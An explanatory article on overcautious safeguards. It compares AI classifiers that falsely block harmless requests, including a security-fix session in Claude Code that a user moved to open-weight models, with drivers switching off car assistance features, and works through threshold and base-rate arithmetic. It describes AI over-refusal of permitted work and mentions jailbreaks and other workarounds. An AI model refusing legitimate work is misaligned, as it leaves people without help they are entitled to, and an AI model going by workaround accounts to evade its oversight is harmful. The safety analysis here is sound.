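# How users get around overcautious AI safeguards, and what that costs safety

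## What an overcautious safeguard is

A safeguard is any measure that stops, redirects or interrupts an AI system's work to prevent harm. AI developers use safeguards mainly to deny help to people who want, for instance, to attack computer networks or make biological weapons, but safeguards also block some harmless work by mistake. A safeguard is overcautious when it blocks harmless work more often than the harm it prevents justifies, and people who keep running into one may look for a way around it. Researchers studied the same problem in car and aircraft warning systems long before it arose with today's AI models, and some of the vocabulary comes from their work.

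A car's lane departure warning, which beeps when the car crosses a lane marking, can be an overcautious safeguard. Most such systems find the markings with a camera and use the turn signal to tell whether the driver means to change lanes, according to ITS International. A driver who changes lanes without signalling therefore hears a warning, and shifted lanes at roadworks can trigger more. The beeping is irritating when nothing dangerous is happening, and on many cars one button turns it off. *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by car insurers, found lane systems switched off in nearly half the cars checked. *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024), also from the IIHS, found them off in only 13%.

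The software engineer Herman Õunapuu described a similar case in *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a post on the blog ./techtipsy. He had asked Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, to look for easy security improvements in a product he was working on. It found an oversight that took one line to fix, but then a safeguard stopped the work. Anthropic has an exemption programme for such cases, but Õunapuu objected to its terms, which included a wait of several business days and a copy of an identity document. He turned instead to open-weight models such as GLM 5.3, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. He used them to confirm the flaw, help fix it and check the fix.

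A lane warning is meant mainly to protect the person who hears it, whereas the safeguard in Claude Code is meant to protect third parties from someone else who might send nearly the same request and then attack them.

### Blocks, refusals, fallbacks and jailbreaks

A false block is a harmless request that a safeguard refuses, redirects or interrupts. A missed harm is a harmful request that the safeguard lets through. Statisticians call these false positives and false negatives. For cars, "nuisance alert" is the more useful term. It means a warning that the driver finds unnecessary even if it is technically correct, as in the example, where the car did cross the line.

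A safeguard may lack the facts that determine whether a block is false. In *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, a German article on the Õunapuu case, Cornelißen (2026) points out that Anthropic's usage policy does not prohibit security research on systems that the user owns or operates. But a filter cannot determine who owns a project, because it has only the request, which looks like preparation for an attack.

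Õunapuu's post does not name the Claude model involved, so it is hard to say which rules applied. Anthropic has published a list of what the safeguards on one model, Claude Fable 5, should and should not block. Fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities counts as benign, and Anthropic regards blocks there as probable false positives. Looking for vulnerabilities that other tools can already find falls under "low-risk dual use", and Anthropic deliberately blocks a large fraction of those requests. If the same list applied to Õunapuu's session, the repair was benign, but the search that led to it was the kind of request Anthropic sometimes intends to block.

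One form of safeguard is refusal, in which the model itself declines to help because its developer trained it to. *Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026) describes the usual training in two steps. The developer first shows the model example prompts with ideal responses. Human reviewers or other models then rank pairs of responses, and the developer uses the rankings to train the model to favor the kind that ranks higher. The paper also separates refusals in which the model "should not" answer from those in which it "cannot" because it lacks a skill or information. Only a "should not" refusal is a safeguard. Over-refusal is a model's tendency to decline harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

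A classifier is an AI system, separate from the main model and usually smaller, that checks requests or answers and blocks those it flags as risky. Some products use a fallback, sending the flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. On Fable 5, the user sees a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that wrote the answer, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block.

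A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. It may unlock one narrow behaviour or a whole class of behaviours. The term applies whatever the user's motive, so someone with a harmless task can use a jailbreak too.

### The threshold trade-off

For each request, a classifier of the usual kind computes a score that rises with the apparent risk. The developer chooses a threshold, *t*, and the system blocks whatever scores at or above it. Two error rates follow from that choice:

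- F(*t*), the false-block rate, is the share of harmless requests that score at or above *t*.
- M(*t*), the miss rate, is the share of harmful requests that score below *t*.

Lowering the threshold blocks additional requests. Some of these are harmful, so M falls, and some are harmless, so F rises. Raising the threshold does the opposite. As long as the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap, no threshold brings both M and F to zero.

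In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that it sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, because a wider band lets fewer harmful requests through. It calls this band a safety margin. Designers of car collision warnings face the same choice when they decide how early to warn the driver. An early warning gives the driver longer to react, but Jones explains in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* that it is also more likely to be unnecessary, either because the sensor was wrong or because the hazard has gone away by itself. Jones adds that frequent unnecessary alerts make drivers trust the system less.

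Catching slightly more harmful requests can mean wrongly flagging many more harmless ones. Suppose a detector catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Suppose also that the scores of the two groups form bell curves of the same width, with harmful requests scoring higher on average. If the developer lowers the threshold until the detector catches 99% of harmful requests, the share of harmless requests it flags will rise from 1% to 5%.

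Only a better detector, one that moves the two curves further apart, can reduce both errors at once. If the distance between the curves grew by about a sixth, the developer could pick a threshold that made both errors rarer than at the original setting, catching 98% of harmful requests and flagging 0.5% of harmless ones.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Anthropic that evaluates a model's answer together with the request that prompted it. The earlier version judged answers in isolation. In the new system, a classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one that uses more. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor, and better resisted attempts to break it.

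A drop in blocks is not enough to show that a detector has improved, since a developer can get the same drop by raising the threshold or narrowing what it counts as harmful. Showing improvement also requires the number of missed harms, which outsiders rarely see. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% after Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier. The new classifier was better at telling harmless questions from risky ones, but Anthropic had also rewritten the rules to exempt more benign uses, so the 85% reflects both changes. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks for Fable 5.2, the November 2026 version, than for Fable 5.1. It also relays Anthropic's statement that the safeguards were as robust as before.

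A detector that relies on text alone also can't distinguish a company's own engineer from an intruder if they send the same words about the same code. It would need other information, such as who the user is and what authority they have.

### Why most blocks fall on harmless users

The share of blocks that are mistaken depends on how rare harmful requests are, as well as on the detector's error rates. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and uses a detector that blocks 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. It blocks 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of its 10,094 blocks are of harmless requests.

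In general, if *b* is the share of requests that are harmful (the base rate), *c* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* its false-block rate, then the share of blocks that are correct is

*bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

With *b* at one in ten thousand, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. If one request in a hundred were harmful, about half of the requests the same detector flagged would be harmful. To match that at the lower base rate, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than one harmless request in about 10,000. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because the detector is right on 99% of all requests, while a filter that blocked nothing would be right on 99.99%.

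The table applies the three settings from the threshold example to the same million requests.

| Setting | Harmful requests caught | Harms missed | False blocks | False share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 99.1% |
| Same detector, lower threshold | 99 | 1 | 49,995 | 99.8% |
| Better detector | 98 | 2 | about 5,000 | 98.1% |

Even with the better detector, 98 of every 100 blocks are false. The system that Cunningham and colleagues built would also have this problem. If it flagged 0.05% of a million requests, it would block 500, and if only 100 of the million were harmful, at least 400 of those blocks would be false. These calculations assume a share of harmful requests, and the real share will differ between products and subjects.

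Collision warnings in cars have the same problem. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) examines these warnings. Impending crashes are so rare for any one driver that even a sensitive detector will give mostly false alarms.

Harmless users never see the 95 correct blocks, only false ones, so the safeguard looks wrong to them every time it blocks something. False blocks are also concentrated among people whose ordinary work resembles the harmful kind. Anthropic tells users on its Fable 5 help page to expect high fallback rates even on routine cybersecurity tasks. An overall false-block rate of 1% can mean almost no false blocks for a novelist and several a day for a security engineer.

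The detector in the example is not necessarily overcautious. It makes about 105 false blocks for each harmful request it stops, which is worthwhile if the harm in question is a biological weapon. A better test is whether the last increase in strictness was worthwhile. Moving the original detector to the lower threshold stops 4 more harmful requests and adds 39,996 false blocks, or about 10,000 for each extra harmful request stopped. The stricter setting is overcautious if preventing one such harm is not worth 10,000 interruptions. But this test works only if all the interrupted users keep using the product as before.

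### Disuse

Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley gave the standard account of why they may not in a 1997 paper on how people work with automation. By use they meant an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Their scheme also has one term, abuse, for poor decisions by designers and managers, and two for ways in which the operator's own decision can go wrong. As Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army report, summarise them, misuse is relying on an automated aid too much and disuse is using it too little. (Writers on AI safety usually mean something else by misuse, namely putting a model to harmful ends.)

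Parasuraman and Riley saw false alarms as a common cause of disuse. In their account, designers choose a threshold without considering the base rate, or how rarely the danger occurs, so the alarm is usually wrong and operators stop heeding it. The distrust can spread from one alarm to others. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) describes an air traffic control system in which a conflict alert often goes off falsely and sounds just like the other alarms. This can create a "cry wolf" effect, in which controllers start to ignore system alerts in general.

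False alarms do not always drive people away. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) cites research suggesting that people may keep depending on a diagnostic aid after its reliability drops below roughly 75%, when they would do better to ignore it. The amount of disuse that a given rate of false blocks causes should therefore be measured in each setting. It probably also depends on what else a person has to give up. The driver who silences the lane warning can still use the car, whereas Õunapuu had to take the work to a different model.

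A user who meets a false block can accept it, either by dropping the task or by settling for the fallback model's answer. The user can also reword the request and try again, switch the safeguard off if the product allows it, change to another product, or try a jailbreak. All of these responses except acceptance are workarounds, meaning things a user does to get the work done despite a safeguard.

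## How often drivers switch off assistance features, and why

Disuse is fairly easy to measure in cars because a car stores its settings, so a researcher can check which features are on without relying on the driver's memory. Studies have found that the share of drivers who leave a feature off ranges from almost none to two in three. The range is partly due to what drivers think of each feature and partly due to how the researchers counted.

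### What the features do

Lane departure warning beeps, flashes a symbol, or shakes the steering wheel or seat, depending on the version. Lane-keeping assistance, which American researchers often call lane departure prevention, returns a drifting car to its lane by steering or by braking lightly on one side. Most recent cars have both, and researchers often treat them as one system that counts as on if either is working.

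Forward collision warning alerts the driver to an imminent crash with something ahead but does not brake. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes itself. Speed assistance gets the speed limit from a camera that reads road signs, a road database, or both. It displays the limit and uses a symbol or sound to warn a driver who exceeds it. Some versions also slow the car.

### What observers found at dealerships

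The IIHS first checked settings at Honda dealerships in Maryland and Virginia, in cars that owners had brought in for service. IIHS's *Crashes avoided* (2016) reports that of 184 cars with both lane departure warning and forward collision warning, about a third had the lane warning on and all but one had the collision warning on. Both features kept their setting from one trip to the next, so a warning that was off had probably been off for a while.

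A general dislike of gadgets can't explain the gap between the two warnings, because the same drivers made both choices. The controls might explain it. Drivers could turn off the lane warning by pressing one button, but on the Accord and the Odyssey they had to go through several menu steps to turn off the collision warning. Only the CR-V also had a button for its collision system, and all six CR-Vs in the sample had that system on. If CR-V owners had disliked it as much as Honda owners in general disliked the lane warning, the chance of finding it on in all six would have been about one in 700. If a third of them had wanted it off, the chance would still have been about 9%. The button therefore can't explain the whole gap, but it could explain some of it.

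A more likely cause is how often each warning interrupts the driver. Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024) point out in *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* that lane alerts are much more frequent in normal driving than collision alerts. Many drivers trigger even more of them by changing lanes without signalling. Ian Reagan, who led the Honda study, feared that people would see the feature as a "turn-signal nanny".

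Nearly every Honda driver left collision warnings on, even though most of those warnings are false alarms, if Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba are right. So a high share of false alarms does not seem to be enough to make drivers switch a feature off. The number of interruptions per trip and how bad the accident would be if the warning were right probably matter more.

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2018), in *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies*, extended the count to nine manufacturers. In 2016 they observed 983 cars with some kind of lane system at service departments and found the system switched on in 51%. Front crash prevention (collision warning, automatic braking or both) was on in 93% of the cars that had it, and blind spot monitoring in 99%. The researchers also surveyed owners and matched the answers to the cars. Drivers with the lane system off were more likely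 to consider its warnings distracting and unnecessary.

The sample covered nine makes, so the researchers could compare designs. Lane warnings that vibrated were on in 54% of cars and those that beeped in 46%, according to the IIHS. Systems that steered or braked were on more often than systems that only warned. The system was on in 86% of Volvo XC90s, the only model whose driver had to go through a menu to turn it off. This is weak evidence that the menu kept drivers from turning the system off, because the XC90 also steered itself back into its lane, and people who buy Volvos may care more about safety than most.

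Reagan and colleagues also found that lane systems were switched on less often in cars with higher mileage. This may be because drivers leave a new feature on until it has irritated them enough times, but people who drive long distances may also differ from other drivers in other ways.

### The rise to 87%

Results were very different in 2023, when observers recorded the settings of 2,384 cars at ten dealerships around Washington, DC, from August to October. The cars came from six makes and model years 2017 to 2023. Cox and colleagues report that 87% of the cars with lane-keeping had a lane system on. The steering or braking function was active in 76%, and only the warning was on in the other 11%.

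The average hides large differences between makes.

| Make | Cars | Main lane alert, besides a visual one | Off switch | Lane system on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kia | 41 | Sound | Button | 56% |
| Hyundai | 202 | Sound | Button | 63% |
| Honda | 374 | Vibration, then sound | Button or menu, by model | 75% |
| Ford | 325 | Vibration | Button | 78% |
| Volvo | 724 | Vibration | Mostly menu | 93% |
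| Mazda | 718 | Driver chooses vibration or sound | Button or menu, by model | 99% |

Mazda and Volvo make up 60% of the sample because the observers deliberately spent longer at their dealerships. In the other four makes combined, 683 of 942 cars had the lane system on, or 73%. The jump from 51% to 87% therefore overstates the change. Some of it is real, because use also rose within Ford, Honda and Volvo, three of the makes that appear in both studies. (Mazda was the fourth, but the earlier study included only two Mazdas with lane-keeping, both with it on.)

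Three design changes happened at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Lane-keeping replaced plain warnings, rising from 44% of the cars in 2016 to 99%. Most makes replaced sound with vibration. About half of the cars now have the off switch in a menu, whereas previously only the XC90 did.

Cox and colleagues tried to separate the effect of how drivers switch a lane system off from the effect of what the system does. Systems controlled through a menu were on in 93% of cars, and those controlled by a button were on in 81%. After adjusting for make, age, mileage and driver, they found that menu-controlled systems were 15% more likely to be on. Systems with lane-keeping were 54% more likely to be on than those that only warned, but that estimate is based on just 22 warning-only cars.

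Mazda's cars allow a comparison of buttons and menus within one make. Lane-keeping was on in 99% of the 452 Mazdas with a button that turned it off permanently, and in all 254 that kept the permanent setting in a menu. The cars with the menu setting also had a button that turned lane-keeping off for the current trip only, and the observers could not tell how often drivers pressed it. Since so few drivers with the permanent button had turned the system off, an easy off switch probably matters mainly when drivers already want the feature off.

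The table's best comparison of alert types is between Ford, Hyundai and Kia, which all used a button. Ford's vibrating system was on in 78% of cars, while the audible systems of Hyundai and Kia were on in 63% and 56%. The three systems may differ in other ways, such as how well they detect lane markings. But a large field test that Cox and colleagues cite had a similar result. Drivers who could choose between a vibrating seat and a beep preferred the seat by nine to one, and they kept the lane warning on about twice as much as drivers whose car could only beep.

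Simulator experiments come closer to isolating the effect of false alarms. In one that Cox and colleagues cite, drivers liked a lane warning more when it gave fewer false alarms, but the study didn't measure whether they switched it off. Cox and colleagues also cite a finding that the lane-keeping systems owners most often left on in 2016 steered earlier than the others and prevented more drifts. This suggests that drivers don't simply want less intervention. They may put up with an early correction if they can tell that it works.

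### Speed alerts and factory settings

A feature can be off without the driver having rejected it, as speed assistance shows. Cox and colleagues found a speed warning on in 70% of the 1,214 cars that had one. Of the 763 cars that could also sound an alert, only 14% had the sound on. The audible speed alert was therefore the feature least often on, but that does not necessarily make it the least popular.

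The owner's manual of one Mazda model says the factory setting displays the limit but leaves the warning off, and 77% of the Mazdas in the study had that setting. If other Mazda models have the same factory setting, most of those owners may never have changed it. Of the 19 Hyundais and Kias that could sound an alert, 16 had it on, which suggests that dislike of the alerts isn't universal, though the sample is tiny.

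Drivers' acceptance of speeding alerts also depends on how far over the limit they are when the alert sounds. In a survey of US drivers by the same institute, 80% said they would accept an audible alert at 10 mph over the limit, but only 30% said they would accept one at 1 to 2 mph over. On the Hondas and Mazdas whose manuals Cox and colleagues consulted, the factory setting triggered the alert as soon as the car exceeded the limit.

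Front crash prevention remained popular, though fewer drivers could now keep it switched off, because most new cars either have no off switch for automatic braking or turn it back on at every start. The observers therefore counted only the 293 cars that kept the driver's setting between starts, and found automatic braking on in 93% of them. The Ford F-150 had the highest switch-off rate, at 14%. The off switch has a practical purpose on that pickup truck, because owners may fit a snow plough or other equipment to the front bumper.

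All these counts come from cars at brand dealerships in the Washington area, where people are richer and more urban than the average American driver. An observer at a service desk also sees the settings at only one moment and can't tell what the driver does on a winding road. Data recorders in crashed cars show that the gap between front crash prevention and lane warning also exists on the road. In Hondas from model year 2016 onwards, a study that Cox and colleagues cite found front crash prevention on just before the crash about twice as often as lane warning.

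### What drivers report in surveys

Surveys cover more kinds of drivers but depend on what people remember and how they understand the question. The UK consumer group Which? surveyed car owners in January 2025 and found that 54% turned off at least one of five main assistance features at least some of the time. Passingham's *Is technology ruining new cars?* gives the results by feature: 46% for speed assistance, 42% for lane-keeping, 34% for automatic emergency braking, 32% for attention monitoring and 30% for blind spot monitoring. The article gives the sample size as 1,584, and the press release gives it as 1,561.

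Two months later the UK road safety charity Brake surveyed 2,016 drivers and found that only 10.3% had switched off lane-keeping. Much of the gap between the two surveys comes from which drivers they counted. Which? appears to have counted only drivers whose cars have the feature, since its press release describes them as users. Brake's 10.3% is 157 people out of about 1,525, a total consistent with counting everyone who reported having at least one of the seven features on its list. Many of them had, say, a reversing camera but no lane-keeping to switch off.

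About 36% of drivers, or roughly 700 people, told Brake that their car had lane-keeping. The 157 who reported switching it off are about 22% or 23% of that group. Counting only drivers whose cars have the feature also raises the switch-off rate for speed assistance from 11% to about 25%, and for automatic emergency braking from 6% to about 14%.

The corrected lane-keeping figure is still only a little over half of the 42% that Which? found. The wording of the two questions may explain part of the gap. Brake asked "Have you switched off any of these safety features?" Taken literally, that includes anyone who turns lane-keeping off some of the time, but people may hear it as asking about features they have stopped using altogether. A driver who turns lane-keeping off only for narrow country roads might therefore answer no to Brake, but yes to Which?, which asked about switching it off "at least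 some of the time".

Many newer cars also switch lane-keeping back on at every start, so drivers who dislike it have to turn it off each trip, and "some of the time" describes what they do fairly well. After the correction, the Which? figures are roughly twice the Brake figures for lane-keeping, speed assistance and emergency braking. That suggests the remaining difference comes mostly from the question or the sample rather than from any one feature.

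The figures for emergency braking should be treated with some caution. A third of UK owners say they turn it off at times, while observers in the United States found it switched on in more than nine out of ten cars. The countries, cars and time spans differ, but some drivers may also be mistaken about which feature they turned off. In the Brake survey, 18% of respondents did not know or were not sure what safety features their car had.

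Two Australian surveys from 2025 seem to disagree even more. *Why using your car's safety features matters* (2025), from the car insurer AAMI, reports that one in five drivers had turned off at least some of their car's safety features. Hines's *New IAG study* reports that a larger rival, IAG, working with Queensland University of Technology, found that 60% turn such features off. The polling firm Pureprofile did the fieldwork for both, in June and August.

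The results again differ largely because the surveys sampled different drivers. Suncorp Group's *New AAMI Crash Index research* (2025) describes the AAMI sample as representative of Australian car drivers, while IAG's 2,024 respondents all drove cars with assistance features. The two results would match if about a third of AAMI's respondents had such a car. That share is plausible given a projection, cited by Hines, that about 40% of Australian vehicles will have these features by 2031.

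Insurance News' *Call for driver training as high-tech safety features prove a turn-off* cites a lower figure from the same IAG report, with almost half of drivers turning features off "on a regular basis". The 60% figure presumably also includes drivers who do so only occasionally.

AAMI found that one in five drivers had turned off an assistance feature. Of those, 45% had turned off or turned down lane warning or lane-keeping, which is about 9% of all drivers. Haghani, Vij and colleagues (2025) write in *Driver assist technology saves lives* that nearly 45% of drivers have turned off lane-keeping, apparently applying AAMI's figure for that smaller group to all drivers.

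Truck drivers in Germany show the sharpest contrast between features. The German Road Safety Council, DVR (2026), commissioned a survey of 507 of them, in which 56% reported regularly deactivating lane-keeping and 4.6% the emergency brake. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) adds that 59% do not use their assistance systems continuously. Trans.info's *More than half of truck drivers disable driver assistance systems* reports that only 19% switch systems off frequently and another 40% do so occasionally. The 56% who "regularly" deactivate lane-keeping must therefore include many who do so only occasionally, unless the percentage refers only to drivers who switch something off. Either way, about twelve times as many drivers regularly deactivate lane-keeping as the emergency brake.

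| Survey | Who the percentage covers | What it counts | Any feature | Lane-keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which? | UK owners, apparently with the feature | Off at least some of the time | 54% | 42% |
| Brake | UK drivers with any listed feature | Has switched off | about 30% | 10%, or about 23% of those who have it |
| AAMI | Australian drivers in general | Has turned off or down | about 20% | about 9% |
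| IAG | Australian drivers with assistance features | Turns off | 60% | not given |
| DVR | German truck drivers | Not in continuous use; for lane-keeping, regularly off | 59% | 56% |

### How much annoyance explains

For lane systems, annoyance is the reason drivers give most often. Of the 157 people who told Brake that they had switched off lane-keeping, 60% said they found it annoying. Another common answer, at 23%, was that they did not think it would make them safer, and 11% did not understand what it did. (Respondents could evidently give more than one reason, as the answers add up to more than 100%.)

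In the Which? survey, half of those who turned off lane-keeping called it dangerous, annoying or distracting. A 75-year-old woman from Greater Manchester said it was terrifying when her Hyundai's wheel suddenly turned as she steered around parked cars. Insurance News reports that IAG's respondents also worried about losing control of the car, although distraction by alerts was the leading barrier to use.

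Annoyance is less of a reason for switching off the other features. Most people who disabled speed assistance told Which? that they did not need it. In the Brake survey, drivers who had switched off reversing sensors, drowsiness warnings or the emergency stop signal (which alerts the driver behind) chose "I don't think it will make me safer" more often than "I found it annoying". For automatic emergency braking, the two reasons were about equally common.

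Across all seven features, drivers reported 806 cases of switching one off. They cited annoyance in about 40% of cases, doubt about the benefit in about 33%, and not understanding the feature in about 17%. Annoyance played a larger role in AAMI's findings, where 69% of those who had turned something off found the features too annoying, distracting or sensitive, and 23% believed they did not need them. But AAMI's annoyance category is broader, and lane systems make up a larger share of its cases.

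Lack of instruction may add to both kinds of complaint, since a driver who does not know why the truck has just pulled to the left may well find it annoying. According to ETSC, 53% of the German truck drivers felt bothered or distracted by warnings, errors and interventions, and 32% had received no briefing on the systems. The DVR also found that drivers did not use lane-keeping when they could not see its value, did not understand why it intervened, or felt patronised by it. Hines reports that in IAG's road study, a single supervised drive raised the share of people who saw no barriers to using the features from 8% to 18%, or from about four to about nine of the 50 participants.

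The answers "annoying" and "unnecessary" are also hard to separate. A beep in an empty lane annoys people because they don't need it, and the American owners who had their lane systems off complained of both. Someone who sees no danger in drifting over the line will probably find even an accurate warning irritating.

The dealership counts suggest that annoyance matters more than these answers imply. Kia and Mazda drivers presumably need help staying in lane about equally often, yet the lane system was on in 56% of the Kias and 99% of the Mazdas. Differences between the buyers could explain part of that gap, and the Kia sample is small. But if drivers switched lane systems off mainly because they thought they didn't need them, use would not vary so much by make. Annoyance, including distraction from frequent alerts and discomfort from unwanted tugs at the wheel, probably explains at least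 half of the cases in which drivers switch lane systems off. For speed assistance and the other features, the share is closer to a third or two-fifths, and many of those drivers might leave the feature off even if it never gave a false alert.

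## What keeps car safety features switched on

Carmakers can make a safety feature less annoying or harder to turn off, and governments can require it by law. An American rule that cars must not start until people buckled up lasted less than 15 months, but later laws against driving unbelted helped raise belt use to 85%.

### Making features less annoying

The simplest way to cut unnecessary alerts is to make the system less sensitive. Smy reports in *Australian drivers are turning off "annoying" safety systems, study shows* that the Chinese brand Leapmotor recalibrated some assistance features on its C10 after customers and journalists called them too sensitive. Mitsubishi made the driver monitoring in its Triton pickup less sensitive in 2024. But lower sensitivity can also reduce protection. Yousif Al-Ani is an engineer at Thatcham Research, a British company that assesses vehicle risk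 for insurers. He told Which? that a car set up to intervene sooner is more insurable "but also more annoying to drive".

Better sensing eases that conflict. A lane system that relies on the turn signal can't distinguish a driver drifting off the road from one steering around a parked van without signalling. A camera aimed at the driver's eyes helps, because a driver who is looking at the road and turning the wheel probably means to cross the line. The system can then stay quiet for that driver and still step in for one looking at a phone.

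Timing can also depend on the driver. Euro NCAP, which awards safety ratings to new cars in Europe, gives points for this in its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026). Collision warnings or automatic braking must trigger at least 200 milliseconds earlier for a distracted driver, who reacts more slowly, than for an attentive one. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 5.6 metres in that time. Attentive drivers get fewer unnecessary warnings because their warnings come later.

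The same protocol gives carmakers some choice of alert. A distraction warning must include a visual signal and either sound or vibration, so a carmaker can use vibration instead of a beep. If the car also adjusts its braking or steering support when the driver is distracted, it may stop repeating the warning for the rest of the journey once the driver has acknowledged it.

### How the 2026 ratings score annoyance

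Euro NCAP also scores how lane-keeping feels to the driver. Its *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions Protocol* (2026) offers five points for "driver acceptance", as many as for keeping a drifting car from running off the edge of the road. Two of the five are for steering that the driver can easily override. To test this, a robot holds the wheel against the system, and the torque it needs must not exceed 3 newton-metres, with a tolerance of 0.5. On a typical steering wheel, 3 newton-metres is about the force of a 1.6-kilogram weight hanging from the rim.

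The correction must also pass one of two smoothness tests. One limits how fast the wheel may turn, from 20 degrees per second when the car drifts slowly to 40 when it drifts faster. The other measures the car's sideways position two seconds after its closest approach to the edge, to catch systems that swerve the car back across the lane.

A car earns the remaining three points for linking lane-keeping to the driver's attention. When the driver is attentive, sober and awake, and is steering as if to cross the line on purpose, the system must back off, either by not intervening or by making its steering much easier to override. It must not back off at a road edge or when another vehicle is oncoming or overtaking. Full sensitivity must return immediately if the driver becomes distracted or impaired, and within a second if the camera can no longer determine the driver's state.

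| What Euro NCAP rewards | Points |
|---|---|
| Lane-keeping that is easy to overrule and corrects smoothly | 2 |
| Lane-keeping that eases off for an attentive driver crossing a line on purpose | 3 |
| Correct speed limit shown over more than 80% of the distance driven | 2 |
| Correct speed limit at enough of the points where it changes | 2 |

A car with harsh lane-keeping does not earn these points, but Euro NCAP does not deduct any others. Press reports often describe the same change in Australia as a penalty. ANCAP, which rates new cars for Australia and New Zealand, developed its 2026 criteria with Euro NCAP. It promised to reward assistance systems for "smooth, intuitive operation" as well as technical performance (ANCAP, 2025). According to CarSauce's *ANCAP Finally Declares War on Annoying Car Safety Systems*, ANCAP has also adopted the link to driver attention and has told carmakers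 they can use a vibrating steering wheel instead of an alarm.

The incentive is modest. The new ratings have four stages, each scored out of 100, and a maker that ignored acceptance entirely would probably lose about five points in one of them. It could still sell the car, because the ratings are not a legal requirement.

### Making features harder to turn off

To earn any points under Euro NCAP's lane protocol, a car must switch emergency lane-keeping on at the start of every journey, and a single quick press of a button must not be enough to turn it off. Turning it off therefore takes more effort, and drivers who want it off have to repeat that effort every journey.

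If a safety feature stays off once disabled, a driver who turns it off after one bad experience can lose its protection for years. If it comes back on at each start, the driver has it again the next morning, when the annoyance may have passed. But someone who makes two trips a day and never wants the feature must turn it off more than 700 times a year. The Car Expert's *What is Intelligent Speed Assist and can you turn it off?* points out that having to go through several touchscreen menus each time makes the feature seem more intrusive. Some carmakers provided quick shortcuts and later made the process longer.

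Obstacles like these also make it harder to infer drivers' preferences from how many cars have a feature switched on. Suppose 40 of every 100 owners would prefer to have a lane warning off. If one press turns it off for good, nearly all 40 may press it, leaving the warning on in about 60 cars. If the setting is deep in a menu and half of the 40 never look for it, the warning will be on in 80 cars, even though the owners' opinions are the same.

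The observer would also find 80 warnings on if only 20 owners disliked them and the button were easy to press. The count alone can't show whether owners accept the warnings or just haven't bothered to turn them off. It is even less informative for a feature that turns back on at each start, because an observer who starts the car will find the feature on no matter what the owner does. Recording how often drivers press the off switch would be more informative, as would giving otherwise identical cars different switches.

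Automatic braking works equally well whether drivers leave it on because they like it or because they never found how to turn it off, so it can save lives in either case. A warning works only if the driver reacts, so keeping it on does little good if the driver has learned to ignore it. Hard-to-find switches therefore make more sense for features that brake or steer by themselves than for warnings, provided the interventions are usually right.

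### The EU speed-assistance rule

The European Union's General Safety Regulation has required speed assistance on new vehicle types since 2022, according to ETSC, and on all new cars since 7 July 2024, according to RAC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance mandatory on all new cars from Sunday 7 July*. The requirement does not apply in Great Britain, which has its own approval rules, but The Car Expert reports that almost every new car sold there has the feature because carmakers rarely build a separate version without it.

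The car must determine the speed limit and alert a driver who exceeds it. Some systems also make the accelerator harder to press, but the driver can always go faster by pressing more firmly. The driver can also switch the system off, but it comes back on whenever the car restarts, even after a stop of a few seconds.

The rule thus requires the maker to fit the feature and turn it on, but lets the driver override it every day. That concession probably made the rule possible. British stakeholders interviewed for a University of Sheffield project regarded an override as a condition for making speed assistance compulsory, according to Road Safety Knowledge Centre's *Promoting Intelligent Speed Assistance to Reduce UK Road Traffic Crashes* (2025). But in an IIHS survey of 1,802 American drivers that Parmar describes in *Most Drivers in U.S. Support Anti-Speeding Technology in Vehicles, Survey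 Shows*, about half said they would not mind stronger versions that stiffen the pedal or limit speed automatically.

### Errors where the limit changes

A compulsory alert is especially irritating when it is wrong. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* explains that a speed limit assist system passes the EU's approval test if it recognises the correct limit over at least 90% of the distance travelled and displays it within two seconds of passing the sign. To examine what that test misses, Thatcham Research drove an MG ZS, a BMW i5 and a Tesla Model Y for more than three weeks, covering about 4,500 miles, Auto Express reports. Each time the limit changed, the team recorded whether the car showed the right number.

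The worst performer, the MG, showed the correct speed limit over 91.3% of the distance but at only 74.3% of the places where the limit changed, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. The best car was correct over 98% of the distance and at 90% of the changes, according to Bodyshop Magazine's *Thatcham Research calls for Intelligent Speed Assist rethink*. *Drivers are turning off safety systems because they don't trust them* (Doyle, 2026) reports that some cars displayed limits that do not exist in British law, including 5 mph and 100 mph.

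Measuring accuracy by distance hides these errors because long stretches with a single limit make up most of the distance. A drive might cover 50 miles of motorway, then 10 miles through towns where the limit changes every half mile. A car that shows the right limit on the motorway but the wrong one on half of the 20 town sections would be correct for 55 of the 60 miles, or 92%, and would pass a 90% test.

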